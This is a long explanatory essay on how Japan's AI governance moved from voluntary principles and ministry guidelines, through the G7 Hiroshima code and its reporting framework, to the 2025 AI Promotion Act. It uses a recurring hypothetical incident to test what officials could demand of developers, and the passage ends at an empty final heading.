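# Japan's path from voluntary AI principles to the 2025 AI Promotion Act

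## Voluntary principles and company self-governance, 2019 to 2022

From 2019 to 2024 Japan governed artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through official documents that companies did not have to follow. In May 2025 parliament passed the country's first AI statute, the AI Promotion Act (the Act), which promotes AI and contains no penalties. In November 2026 a government panel outlined an amendment that would add binding duties for the most capable systems. At each step Japan chose how far to promote AI and how far to guard against its harms, and the early documents gave more weight to promotion.

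### Terms, ministries and a test case

Soft law means official principles or guidelines that carry no legal duty or penalty, such as a ministry's advice to companies on checking an AI system for bias. Hard law means statutory rules that the state can enforce. For example, Japan's Financial Instruments and Exchange Act requires firms that trade at high speed by algorithm to register with the government and keep transaction records. That act covers one industry, whereas horizontal regulation is one set of binding AI rules for all industries, like the regulation that the European Commission proposed in April 2021. The 2025 Act is a framework act, a looser kind of statute that sets out aims, government bodies and plans and leaves detailed rules to other laws or guidelines.

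Three bodies wrote most of the early documents. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across ministries, published the national principles. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) had held an expert conference on AI since October 2016. It published guidelines for AI research and development in July 2017 and for AI use in August 2019. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) wrote advice for company managers. Kyoko Yoshinaga (2025), a law and policy scholar at Keio University, explains in *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* that MIC was responsible for principles and public trust, and METI for innovation and business practice. The two ministries merged their guidelines in 2024.

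Binding laws already applied to AI in these years. Hiroki Habuka, a former METI official, surveyed them in *Japan's Approach to AI Regulation and Its Impact on the 2023 G7*, a paper for the American think tank CSIS. Large online platforms had to disclose the main factors behind their search rankings, and the personal information act applied to training data as it did to any other data. A negligent developer could owe damages, but victims would struggle to show who had been negligent when a system's output was hard to predict or trace. The Product Liability Act eases that burden of proof but covers only tangible objects, so it may cover a robot but not the program inside it.

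This period's documents can be compared with the later ones on four points: their aims, who has duties under them, what the state may demand, and what happens when someone refuses. The last two are easiest to judge with an example. Suppose a developer's AI system causes a serious incident, such as a failure that injures people. Officials hear of it from another source and ask the developer for details, but the developer refuses to give them. Between 2019 and 2022, no general AI rule required the developer to answer or penalized it for refusing.

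### The Social Principles of 2019

The Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* (March 2019) came from a council of academics and executives. The council's vice-chair, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony's computer science laboratory, also led work on AI principles at Keidanren, the main business federation. The council saw AI mainly as a remedy for labour shortages, an ageing population, rural depopulation and rising public spending. Its central idea was therefore the "AI-Ready Society", one that has changed enough to enjoy the benefits of AI safely. In such a society, people understand AI well enough to use it, companies build their strategies around it, and data exist in a form that it can analyse.

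Three values stand behind the idea: human dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. As Habuka notes in the CSIS paper, the aim was to realise these values through AI, and not to restrict AI for their sake. The council then set out seven principles:

- **Human-centric:** AI must not infringe fundamental rights, and people decide for themselves how to use it.
- **Education and literacy:** everyone should have the chance to learn the basics of AI, mathematics and data science.
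- **Privacy:** protection should match the sensitivity of the personal data.
- **Security:** society should weigh benefits against risks and avoid depending on one or a few types of AI.
- **Fair competition:** dominant countries and companies must not use their position to collect data unfairly.
- **Fairness, accountability and transparency:** people should not suffer unjustified discrimination, and should get explanations suited to the situation.
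- **Innovation:** universities, companies and governments should collaborate across borders, and the government must reform regulations that impede AI.

Innovation therefore has the same rank as privacy or security, and the council did not say which takes priority when innovation conflicts with a protective principle. The innovation principle also comes with an instruction to deregulate. Habuka calls this side of policy regulation "for AI", as opposed to regulation "on AI", and Japan used hard law for it. Revised road traffic laws allowed conditionally automated driving from 2020. In November 2021 the cabinet set up a commission to review about 5,000 rules that hindered digital methods, such as requirements for in-person, on-site inspections.

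The council asked companies that develop or operate AI only to write their own AI principles, in line with the national ones, and follow them. It did not settle what counts as AI, and applied its principles to "highly complex information systems in general". Such a loose scope does little harm in a voluntary text, but a court could hardly enforce it.

The Social Principles closely resemble the international principles adopted the same year. The OECD adopted its AI Principles in May 2019, and the G20 (2019) adopted a version drawn from them in June. METI later wrote that the Social Principles had contributed to the OECD text; Yoshinaga traces Japan's influence to eight principles it proposed as G7 host in 2016. The main difference is how the documents are organized. The G20 listed five principles, on inclusive growth, human-centred values, transparency, robustness and accountability, and put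 skills, investment and innovation-friendly regulation into separate recommendations to governments, whereas Japan included education, fair competition and innovation among its principles.

### METI's case against horizontal regulation

After the principles were agreed, METI asked an expert group how to apply them. Two of its nineteen members came from consumer organisations and the rest from companies, law firms, universities and research bodies. The group's report, *AI Governance in Japan* (METI, 2021), compared four kinds of instrument.

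| Instrument | An example the group discussed | Its conclusion for Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Non-binding guidelines | Singapore's model framework for companies | Write them, to bridge principles and company practice |
| International standards | The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI | Help to lead the work and keep policy in step |
| Binding horizontal regulation | The European Commission's 2021 proposal | Unnecessary "at the moment" |
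| Rules for specific targets | Automated vehicles, medical devices | Respect rule-making within each sector |

This caution was common in July 2021. No government had yet adopted horizontal regulation of AI, and in October 2020 fourteen EU member states, including France and the Netherlands, had asked the Commission to turn to soft law. Conditions in Japan also favored caution. *Japan's Approach to AI Regulation* (Habuka, 2024) lists a severe labor shortage, the lack of a strong reason to regulate, and a culture friendly to AI. The group's own argument has five premises, some stronger than others.

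Statutes struggle to keep up with the speed and complexity of AI, so they miss new risks. That is a good reason to avoid detailed rules, but it does not mean the rules must be voluntary. An earlier METI study group, whose ideas the experts adopted, had proposed goal-based regulation, in which the law sets the value to protect and companies choose the means. Such a law can bind companies without quickly going out of date. A duty to report serious incidents would also stay current for longer, because it does not have to describe the technology.

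One argument against binding rules was that they would hinder innovation. Some of those the group consulted feared that even a voluntary checklist would become an obligation in practice and raise administrative costs. The group added that controls suited to experienced companies could deter beginners from AI altogether. Keidanren and the electronics industry association JEITA had both objected to the Commission about compulsory disclosure of algorithms, out of concern for trade secrets. However, the Commission's proposal graded its duties by risk and put no mandatory requirements on minimal-risk systems, so it would have placed little burden on a beginner with a harmless product. The group also matched several of the proposed requirements, such as those on the coverage of training data, to recommendations already in Japanese quality guidelines. For firms that followed those recommendations,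 much of the added cost would have come from proving that they did.

The risk of a technology depends on its use. Facial recognition that unlocks a phone protects its owner, who can choose not to use it, while cameras that follow crowds through a city raise quite different problems. The group concluded that law should not target a technology as such, and that in fields like cars and medicine the existing regulators understood safety best. It also recorded an opposing view from the University of Vienna, the University of Freiburg and the European Law Institute, which had argued that existing product law, extended where necessary, could deal with physical dangers, but that discrimination and manipulation called for new AI rules. A car regulator is well placed to judge a faulty braking system, but in a sector-by-sector scheme it is much less clear who would deal with manipulation that occurs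 in every sector.

Because companies know their own systems best, the study group wanted to give them incentives to use that knowledge and to explain themselves, with feedback from the public and the government. But a company that knows of a serious failure also has the strongest reason to keep quiet about it. The experts conceded that companies might lack sufficient incentive to use a voluntary guideline. They suggested publicity and perhaps extra points in government procurement as remedies, and proposed a survey to monitor use of the guideline.

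Yoshinaga defends this premise better than the group did. She argues that Japanese companies tend to follow guidelines because they fear damage to their reputation, loss of government support or stricter rules later, and because leading firms sit on the commissions that draft the guidelines. The CSIS paper provides some evidence for this. In it, Habuka mentions AI projects that ended after public criticism and not necessarily because they broke a rule, though the public can criticise only what it can see.

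The group based its formal conclusion against horizontal regulation on industry opinion and on efforts to educate consumers. The industry opinion came largely from comments on the Commission's plans in 2020. Most businesses favoured soft law, and none supported binding rules for every AI application. However, many accepted rules for high-risk uses in theory, provided that the scope was narrow, and comments on rules for remote biometric identification were generally favourable. The comments therefore show opposition to the broadest form of horizontal regulation, but METI's case also depended on opposition to the risk-based form.

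The consumer evidence is even weaker. In a survey by BEUC, the European consumer organisation, 21 percent of consumers had not heard of AI or did not know what it was used for, and 43 percent felt that consumers got too little information. Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency had responded to similar worries in Japan with a handbook on using AI wisely. The experts admitted that literacy alone could not solve the problem, because it depends on companies supplying the information. BEUC had criticised the Commission's original plan for regulating too little.

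The premises make a fair case against a long and detailed AI code in 2021, but a much weaker one against a short list of duties to inform the authorities. Under the Commission's proposal, providers of high-risk systems would have to report serious incidents to the authorities and would face penalties for breaches. METI's earlier study group had suggested an incident investigation committee that could use deferred prosecution as leverage to obtain information from companies. The experts described both approaches and left enforcement for later discussion.

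### The agile governance cycle

On 28 January 2022, METI published the guideline that the experts had recommended, *Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles*. It sets "action targets", with optional examples, for any company whose AI systems could have a certain level of negative impact on society. It is not legally binding, and METI asked companies to treat it as a "companion" and not to follow it rigidly. Under some targets, a company may choose not to set AI goals because it judges its potential harms to be minor, or not to publish information or consult outsiders. It should be prepared to explain such a choice, though no official has the power to demand an explanation.

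The targets follow what METI calls agile governance, which means setting goals and repeatedly revising the means of reaching them instead of fixing detailed rules in advance. A company analyses its conditions and risks, sets goals, designs a management system, runs it and evaluates the results. If the results fall short of the goals, it redesigns the system. It also periodically repeats the analysis of conditions and risks, because a change in technology or public opinion may require different goals.

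METI illustrated the targets with hypothetical companies, and the following example combines their practices. Suppose a small developer plans to sell a model that screens loan applications. It looks up past incidents with similar systems, reads consumer surveys and assesses its own experience. Unfair refusals would be more than a minor harm, so the developer needs to set goals. Because it is new to the field, it adopts the seven Social Principles instead of writing its own.

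The company then compares the system with the goals, a step METI calls gap analysis. The chief technology officer draws up points to check, and the developers report any gaps and their likely effects. To test fairness, they might vary an applicant's attributes independently of one another and measure how much the output changes. A group that includes people from outside the development team then meets to decide whether the effects are acceptable. If they are not, the company rethinks the product, though METI says a gap alone is no reason to stop development.

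Once a lender is using the model, it monitors the output with the developer's help. The company assigns audits of the management system to staff who do not run it, and they report to an auditor under the company's AI governance officer. METI points out an obvious weakness in this arrangement, which is that colleagues make allowances for one another. The developer retrains the model if the lender's customers come to differ from those in the training data, and reconsiders its goals if public opinion turns against automated lending.

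This is sensible management advice, and probably more useful to a small firm than the principles alone. But the company makes every judgement in the cycle, including whether a harm is minor and whether a gap is acceptable. The cycle also depends on knowledge of past failures, which was scarce. METI observed that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,000 incidents, reportedly consisted mostly of lists academics had supplied at the start. It also observed that companies may regard their near misses as intellectual property.

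Suppose the loan model fails badly and METI asks what happened. The guidelines are meant to support voluntary effort so that AI spreads in line with the Social Principles. They place no legal duty on the developer and give the ministry no power to demand an answer. METI asked companies to consider preparing and rehearsing plans for explaining incidents promptly to users, providing relief and preventing a recurrence. This target does not mention reporting to the government. A developer could meet it in full, with a contact point, a responsible officer and a yearly drill, and still refuse to tell officials anything. If the ministry had learned of the incident some other way, the developer would risk its reputation and the ministry's goodwill by refusing.

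## The Hiroshima AI Process and the 2024 guidelines for business

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, ten months after METI issued its governance guideline. Generative AI like ChatGPT produces text, images or computer code on request, and it weakened one of METI's arguments against general AI rules. The ministry's experts had reasoned in 2021 that risk depends on use, so each sector's regulator was best placed to handle it. But the same language model can draft a loan letter, a pupil's essay or a fraudulent email, and its developer cannot know in advance how it will be used.

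### Growth first, with guardrails

In spring 2023, Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) published a white paper that focused first on generative AI as a chance for economic growth. A year later, the LDP's *AI White Paper 2024* (2024) described it as "The Big Bang of AI in Japan".

In May 2023 the government set up the AI Strategy Council, a panel of experts, which published its first list of issues, the *Tentative Summary of AI Issues*, the same month. The summary compared generative AI with the internal combustion engine and said the technology suited Japan unusually well, partly because the workforce was shrinking and people had "positive images of robots and AI". It called for a bold strategy and said computing power and data were the most important things for the government to develop.

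The members also wanted "guardrails". They listed seven concerns: leaks of confidential or personal information, crime becoming easier, disinformation, cyberattacks, the use of AI in schools, copyright and unemployment. Companies and users would first assess the risks themselves. Officials would apply existing laws and guidelines to problems that had already appeared, and consider new responses where existing law might not be enough. This is close to METI's order of preference in 2021. However, the council suggested that the government might directly encourage the main developers to be more transparent. It also wanted Japan to lead international rule-making, since AI crosses borders.

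### The Hiroshima principles and code of conduct

Japan could take that lead because it held the 2023 presidency of the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies. At the Hiroshima summit in May, the leaders agreed to create a forum on fast-growing AI tools, and officials planned a first working meeting for 30 May (Komiya, 2023, *G7 officials to hold first meeting on AI regulation next week*). Ministers met in September, and companies and civil society joined the discussion in Kyoto in October.

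The talks produced eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct, both dated 30 October. The G7 leaders welcomed them in a statement and committed to reviewing and updating them (G7, 2023). On 1 December the digital ministers endorsed a wider package. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2024), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, describe it as the first such policy package the G7's leaders had agreed on. The package extended the principles from developers to everyone who provides or uses advanced AI, "when and as relevant and appropriate", and added a twelfth principle on trustworthy and responsible use.

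The code is for organisations that develop "advanced AI systems", meaning the most capable generative systems and foundation models, which are general-purpose models that other products build on. It gives more detailed guidance on the same eleven points. These points fall roughly into four groups, although several apply at more than one stage.

| Stage | What a developer should do |
|---|---|
| Before release | Identify, evaluate and reduce risks; secure the system against intruders and insiders; protect personal data and intellectual property in the data it uses |
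| At release | Publish the system's capabilities, limits and suitable uses; where feasible, help users to recognise AI-generated content, for example with watermarks |
| After release | Find and fix vulnerabilities and, where appropriate, incidents and patterns of misuse; work towards sharing information and reporting incidents |
| Across the organisation | Publish policies on governance and risk; put safety research first; develop AI for problems such as climate change and health; support international technical standards |

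All of the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is "voluntary guidance", but its principles are more specific than the Social Principles of 2019. A developer that releases a model without describing its limits has clearly departed from the code, whereas it would be hard to show that the same developer had failed to be "human-centric". The wording on incidents is looser. Developers should "work towards" reporting them to other companies, governments, civil society and academics. This was a step forward from METI's 2022 advice on incident plans, which had not mentioned the government, but the principle does not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one.

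### What companies report under the code

In March 2024 the G7 ministers committed to monitoring how organisations apply the code, with support from the OECD. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and launched it in February 2025. It had 39 questions in seven areas, including risk evaluation, security, incident management and the marking of AI content. Any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI in an eligible country could answer. The OECD publishes the answers in full without reviewing or verifying them.

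By late November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports from 44 organisations, 35 of them in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and a South Korean preparatory school had each filed twice. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study of the first 24 reports, found that the range of organisations makes the reports hard to compare. Those 24 ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Several marked multiple questions as "not applicable".

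The companies wrote their reports with different readers in mind. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) draws on interviews with staff at eleven of the companies, seven Japanese and four American, and identifies five audiences, including regulators, business customers and the companies' own employees. Many interviewees valued that reporting made departments talk to one another. They were less keen on having the reports compared, and some participants objected strongly when the researchers showed them a sample ranking.

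In May 2026, the OECD (2026) released a second version of the questionnaire, with separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers. This should make the answers easier to compare. But *Unmitigated?* (2026) points out that the new version has no questions about which risks an organisation faces or which safeguard addresses which risk. A company can therefore describe a thorough process without naming any risk the process must address. The reports are useful to a customer checking whether a supplier has an incident team, but much less useful to an official who wants to know about a particular incident.

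### One set of guidelines for three roles

On 14 February 2024 Japan founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI) within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body, after Britain and the United States had announced similar institutes. AISI was to help develop safety standards, study how to evaluate AI, and investigate safety-related technologies and cases. It has since published a guide to evaluating AI safety and an evaluation tool. Its founding tasks did not include supervising companies, though the government now plans a wider role for it.

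In April 2024 MIC and METI published the AI Guidelines for Business. These merged MIC's guidelines on AI research and development and on AI use with METI's 2022 governance guideline, so companies had one text to consult instead of three. The ministries updated them in November 2024 and March 2025, and again in 2026 with *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2*. The preface gives much the same reasons for soft law as METI's experts gave in 2021.

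The guidelines contain ten common principles. Seven concern a company's own conduct: human-centricity, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency and accountability. The other three, on education, fair competition and innovation, are for companies to pursue together with society. The Social Principles had listed protective and promotional principles together, but the guidelines separate most of the promotional ones from the protective ones. The ministries also reprint the Hiroshima principles and ask businesses involved in any AI system to act on each one as far as it is relevant to their role.

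The main practical change in the 2024 guidelines is that they divide companies into AI developers, AI providers and AI business users. For example, a company that trains a language model is a developer, a software firm that builds the model into a chatbot is a provider, and a chain of hardware stores that uses the chatbot to answer customers' questions on its website is a business user.

The company that trains the model is the developer. It should handle personal and copyrighted data lawfully, check the data and the model for unfair bias, and consider how the model performs in conditions the company did not plan for. It should also explain the model's limits to the software firm and keep records of its work.

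As the provider, the software firm should guard against risks in the finished chatbot, protect users' privacy, deal with security vulnerabilities and document the system's architecture. It also gives the stores terms of service and explains proper use. The stores, as the business user, should keep to those terms, avoid entering personal data inappropriately and tell customers they are dealing with AI. The guidelines do not apply to customers, but the companies should try to protect them from unexpected harm.

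Suppose the chatbot advises customers to mix two cleaning products, and the gas injures several people. The fault might lie in the model, in the way the software firm set it up, or in a use that neither company intended. MIC and METI warn that any company in the chain may have to explain an unexpected incident, so they ask developers to keep records. They leave the companies to divide responsibility among themselves through contracts or voluntary commitments.

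Version 1.2, dated 31 March 2026, clarifies the roles. The law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026) notes that a company that fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a particular purpose) and provides the resulting system now counts as both a developer and a provider. If the software firm fine-tuned the model on product manuals, it would therefore take on both sets of suggested duties.

The new version also covers AI agents, which act on their own towards a goal, and physical AI, such as self-driving vehicles and mobile robots. If the chatbot could order stock by itself, the companies should build in human judgement and give it only the access it needs. Other additions help companies sort their uses of AI into high, medium and low risk. The ministries recommend the list of high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act as one aid for this, so a Japanese company may consult the EU's categories when deciding how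 careful to be, without taking on the EU's legal duties. The ministries have also produced a draft handbook for beginners and a chatbot that answers questions about the guidelines.

### Contracts, courts and companies that stay away

By 2026, Japan's precautionary advice was far more specific than in 2022, especially for advanced systems, but it was still voluntary. One argument for voluntary advice is that it gains force indirectly, because customers write it into contracts and judges use it to decide what a careful company would have done.

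Good evidence supports the part about contracts. In May 2025, Japan's Digital Agency issued rules for the government's own purchases of generative AI. Yoshinaga explains that these rules apply the guidelines' common principles throughout procurement and contracting. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of the first 20 reports, found that companies selling to other businesses disclose information mainly through contracts. Some of Ema and colleagues' interviewees meant their reports to help clients choose suppliers. But a contract binds only the parties to it. The hardware chain can hold the software firm to their agreement, though it may have no agreement with the company that trained the model. A small customer can also rarely dictate terms to a large AI developer.

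The argument that courts could use the guidelines to decide whether a developer was negligent is plausible but less well supported. A judge needs some standard of reasonable care, and official guidelines are an obvious candidate. But Yoshinaga argues at length that soft law works in Japan without citing any judgment that relied on the guidelines, and concedes that stronger measures may be necessary if voluntary compliance fails.

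The objection that a company can ignore the guidelines is legally correct. MIC and METI warn only of lost business if society considers a company's efforts inadequate. Companies can also easily stay out of the Hiroshima reporting process. Meta and the French developer Mistral AI both helped to shape the original questionnaire, but neither had a report on the OECD's list in late November 2026. More than 50 organisations, including Mistral AI, Amazon and SoftBank, had pledged in May to complete the new version, but none of these three had filed a report that year by then. A company may follow the code without filing a report, so this is evidence about disclosure more than about safety. Of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025, 16 voluntarily did so again in 2026, which supports Yoshinaga's view that reputation matters.

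Voluntary rules seem to work fairly well on companies that want to look responsible. They are weakest when a company has something to hide. In 2024, the LDP was already proposing "minimum necessary hard law" alongside soft law.

The chatbot accident is a case of this kind. Suppose officials learn of the injuries from a hospital and ask the model's developer for its test results and records, and the developer refuses. The refusal would go against the Hiroshima principle on reporting incidents and the spirit of the ministries' advice to keep records and be ready to explain. But neither document requires the developer to comply, and neither gives a ministry or AISI the power to compel it.

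Officials could ask the stores and the software firm, which might cooperate but would know little about how the developer trained and tested the model. If a ministry had bought the chatbot itself, it could demand whatever its contract entitled it to. Otherwise the developer might lose some customers but, as in 2022, would face no legal penalty for its silence.

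## Why Japan passed a statute in 2025, and what it says

In February 2024, five legal experts advising the ruling LDP described a scenario much like the chatbot accident, in which an American or European AI model causes trouble in Japan. The developer would respond first to the American and European authorities, which can demand information by law, while the Japanese government would have to wait for whatever the developer chose to share. The experts proposed giving Japan similar powers, but the law parliament passed in May 2025 contained none of them.

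### The 2024 proposals for binding duties

The experts, four practising lawyers and a law professor, belonged to a working group of the LDP's project team on AI. Tonomura, Okada and colleagues (2024), in *Draft on Legal Governance for Promoting Responsible AI*, outlined a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI". The government would designate certain developers of foundation models, according to the scale and purpose of their models. Each designated developer would have seven duties:

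- test its models for safety in especially risky areas, both in-house and with outsiders
- share information about risks with other companies and the government
- invest in security to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training
- encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities
- adopt a way of telling users when generative AI is in use
- publish what its AI can and cannot do
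- support research on the risks of AI to society

The drafters modelled these duties on voluntary promises that large American developers had made in 2023. Much of the content also overlapped with the Hiroshima code, so the main new element was enforcement. The law would state the duties broadly, and companies or industry bodies would write the detailed standards. Designated developers would report regularly to the government or to a body such as AISI. If a developer neglected its duties, or an incident occurred, officials could demand a report or inspect the company's premises. Breaches would lead to fines or criminal penalties, though the drafters did not specify the amounts.

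The draft was a private proposal to the project team, as the Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute explained in *Publishing of a working draft of a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI"* (2024). The LDP drew on it in its white paper that April, which proposed minimal hard law in the form of a framework for models with extremely large risks.

Officials were more hesitant. In May the AI Strategy Team (2024) asked in *Approach to an AI Regulatory Framework* whether developers of large general-purpose models needed legal duties at all. The team, which coordinates AI policy across ministries, noted that rules might make people more confident about using AI, but might also raise costs, discourage companies and prove hard to enforce against developers abroad. For AI that criminals were likely to misuse, the team recorded calls for the power to order improvements and publicly name those responsible.

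### The turn to a lighter law

An AI Policy Study Group began work under the AI Strategy Council on 2 August 2024. At about the same time, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida affirmed that any new law would be friendly to innovation and business (Japan Up Close, 2024). The study group had fourteen members, one of them from a consumer organisation. By mid-September it had heard from fifteen companies, researchers and other bodies, including Google, Microsoft and Meta. It discussed a draft report on 26 December, and the public could comment until 23 January, according to *Reading the New AI Act* (2025) by Shinnosuke Fukuoka, a lawyer who was a member of the group.

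The AI Strategy Council and AI Policy Study Group published the final version, the *Interim Report*, on 4 February 2025. It omitted the designated developers, the seven duties and the penalties. The two bodies wanted to use law only where voluntary effort could not be expected to work, and to rely first on existing statutes. They also doubted that computing power was a good test of which models to regulate, because some small models now performed very well.

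*New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation* (Habuka, 2025) gives several reasons for the change. AI risks are complex, and nobody can yet reliably assess the safety of advanced models. The LDP had lost its majority in the October 2024 election, which made ambitious legislation difficult. The United States was also moving away from regulation. On 20 January 2025, President Donald Trump repealed the previous administration's order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to submit reports.

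The repeal itself cannot explain the draft report, which had been public for almost a month by then. The American election in November could have influenced it, since Trump had promised the repeal during the campaign. A change of experts is also at most a small part of the explanation, because the experts had changed less than the political conditions. Keiji Tonomura and Naoto Ikugai, two of the five who wrote the stricter proposal, sat on the study group, and a third, Atsushi Okada, sat on the council above it.

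Habuka reports that the new prime minister, Shigeru Ishiba, promised parliament a law under which the government would first give guidance and, if that failed, take stronger measures. Ishiba made the promise during a dispute about DeepSeek, a Chinese model that had described the Senkaku Islands, which both Japan and China claim, as Chinese territory.

### The government's case for a new law

The Cabinet Office set out its reasons on a single page, its outline of the AI bill. Japan was behind in developing and using AI, and many people were anxious about it. A new law was therefore necessary on top of the criminal code and the laws for particular industries. The page included these survey results:

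| Share of respondents, in percent | Japan | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals who use generative AI | 9 | 46 | 35 | 56 |
| Companies that use generative AI at work | 47 | 85 | 73 | 84 |
| People who think current laws make AI safe to use | 13 | 30 | 39 | 74 |
| People who think AI needs regulation | 77 | 67 | 65 | 56 |

There is good evidence that Japan was lagging. In 2023 it ranked twelfth in private AI investment, with about $0.7 billion, compared with $67.2 billion in the United States. Britain, which has a smaller economy, attracted more than five times as much as Japan.

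The evidence of anxiety in the last two rows comes from a survey by the accounting firm KPMG of about 1,000 people in each of 17 countries. Japan had the lowest share who thought current laws were sufficient, but the study group noted that the 77 percent of Japanese respondents who favoured regulation was a middling result among the 17. The Cabinet Office showed only four countries, which made Japanese demand for regulation look exceptional.

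The government also linked the two problems, arguing that anxiety kept people from using AI. It made this argument in December 2024 in the Cabinet Office's explanatory papers on the *Bill on the Promotion of Research and Development and Utilization of AI-Related Technology* (2024), submitted to the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which checks the legal form of government bills. The papers cite a newspaper poll from spring 2024, in which about 80 percent of people who had used AI felt more hope than anxiety about its spread, while about 70 percent of those who had never used it felt more anxiety. This fits the government's explanation, but it could also be that hopeful people are more likely to try new technology. Another survey asked people with little wish to use generative AI what would change their minds. The most popular answers were proper monitoring, a way to tell fact from falsehood, and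 rules on privacy, each chosen by only about 22 percent. Better rules might therefore persuade some of the reluctant, but probably not most of them.

If the problem was anxiety about weak laws, the government needed to show what those laws lacked. This was not straightforward, because the study group believed that existing laws already covered most harms. Prosecutors had already used the criminal code against people who put celebrities' faces into sexual videos, wrote a computer virus with generative AI, or invented a female character to defraud people. The group listed fourteen kinds of risk and the main statutes that applied to all but one, the possibility that humans lose control of an AI as capable as themselves.

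The list is useful, but it shows only that a relevant law exists, not that the law would solve the problem. For example, the group named the Basic Act on Suicide Prevention for the case of a person who becomes absorbed in conversations with an AI and commits suicide. That law is itself a framework act, and it is hard to see what it would require of the chatbot's developer.

The group wanted a new law because officials could not respond to problems they did not know about. Officials needed to learn how companies were developing and using AI, and to find the cause when something went badly wrong. They could do neither without the companies' help, so the group thought a statute should allow the government to ask for it. The group also wanted a central body with a legal right to request cooperation from ministries. It admitted that guidelines might leave the state dependent on what companies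 chose to do.

In the papers for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, officials made a different argument, without claiming that the guidelines had failed. Japan already had a basic act on digital society, which dealt with using information, and another on science and innovation, which dealt with research. But AI moves from laboratory to market so quickly that policy had to cover both at once. Neither act had provisions on national security. The officials pointed out that parliament had passed separate framework acts for cybersecurity, space and medical research for similar reasons, and used the medical research act as their model.

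This is a convincing case for a law that coordinates the government, but a weaker one for a law that deals with incidents. Ministries can ask companies questions without a statute, though a statute could oblige the companies to answer.

### What the Act says

The cabinet approved the bill on 28 February 2025 and sent it to parliament, as CSIS noted in *Unpacking Japan's AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka* (2025). The LDP had no majority, so the bill needed votes from other parties. Parliament passed it on 28 May and most of it took effect on 4 June, according to the Cabinet Office's summary of the Act. The chapters on the national plan and the new headquarters were to take effect within three months.

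The Act has 28 articles. *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, classes it as a "fundamental law", or framework act. The government's English text is Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025). Under Article 1, the Act's purpose is to promote AI research and use in a planned way, and so to improve people's lives and the economy. Article 1 does not list safety as a separate aim.

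Under the principles in Article 3, Japan should keep its own ability to develop AI and make its industry more competitive, partly for national security. Policy should cover every stage from basic research to everyday use, and Japan should try to lead international cooperation. The fourth paragraph contains the protective principle. It calls for transparency and other necessary measures because AI used for wrong purposes or in inappropriate ways may assist crime, leak personal information or infringe copyright. The final text is more specific about the dangers than the December draft, which referred only to harm to people's rights and interests in general.

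The Act defines AI very broadly, as technology that replaces human cognition, inference and judgement, along with the information systems built on it. The officials who drafted the definition meant it to include even chips that speed up training and watermarks that identify AI-generated content. As in the Social Principles, this breadth does little harm, because in the Act the definition mostly determines what the government may support.

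Article 7 matters most to companies. It applies to anyone who develops or provides products or services that use AI, or who uses AI in business. They should try to make their business more efficient and create new industries through AI, and they "must cooperate" with the government's measures. The drafters chose this wording deliberately, or at least knowingly, because the medical research act they were copying only required businesses to endeavour to cooperate. The December draft also required universities and research institutes to cooperate, but the final Article 6 only requires them to endeavour to do so.

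Article 13 requires the government to issue guidelines in line with international norms. Article 16 requires it to collect information about AI, analyse cases in which wrongful or inappropriate use has infringed people's rights, and consider responses. Based on its findings, the government gives companies and others guidance, advice and information, or takes "other necessary measures".

Article 16 does not expressly authorize the government to publicly name companies that behave badly, although people sometimes say the government can do this. An official could argue that naming a company counts as providing information or as another necessary measure. The study group wanted the government to tell the public what it learned from serious incidents, which supports that reading. But when the AI Strategy Team recorded the calls for public naming in 2024, it mentioned orders to improve alongside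 them, and the Act expressly provides for neither. The Act also has no procedure for deciding when to publish a name or for hearing the company's objections first.

The rest of the Act is mainly about the state. Under Article 18 the government must adopt an AI Basic Plan, which sets out its policy and the measures it will take. Articles 19 to 28 create the AI Strategic Headquarters to draft the plan and coordinate ministries. The prime minister leads the headquarters, and every other minister is a member. Under Article 25 it may request documents and explanations from ministries, local governments and other public bodies. It may also ask anyone else for cooperation, including private companies, if it finds this "particularly necessary".

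A supplementary article requires the government to review how the Act is working, in light of changes abroad and in society, and to act on the results if necessary, but it sets no date for the review.

### The easiest country for AI

The stated goal of the new policy was to make Japan the easiest place in the world to develop and use AI. The phrase does not appear in the Act. It dates back to the LDP's 2024 white paper, which called for "the world's most AI-friendly country", and it reappeared in the study group's report and the Cabinet Office's outline of the bill.

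The government meant promotion to include more than light regulation. Few Japanese companies can afford the computers and data needed to train a large model, so Article 12 commits the state to building shared computing facilities and datasets for researchers and businesses. Other articles cover training specialists and educating the public. Government offices are to use AI themselves, partly because officials hoped their example would persuade others to do the same. The LDP had also asked ministries to explain more clearly how existing rules on privacy, copyright and medicine apply to AI, since companies unsure of the rules may abandon legal projects.

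Safety is part of the same plan. The Cabinet Office's papers give two reasons for the transparency principle: misuse of AI harms people, which defeats the purpose of the Act, and fear of misuse keeps people from adopting AI. On this view, precaution and promotion rarely conflict, because trustworthy AI is easier to sell. That is often true, but it offers little guidance when a company is tempted to leave out a precaution because it is expensive and customers would never notice its absence.

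### A duty without a penalty

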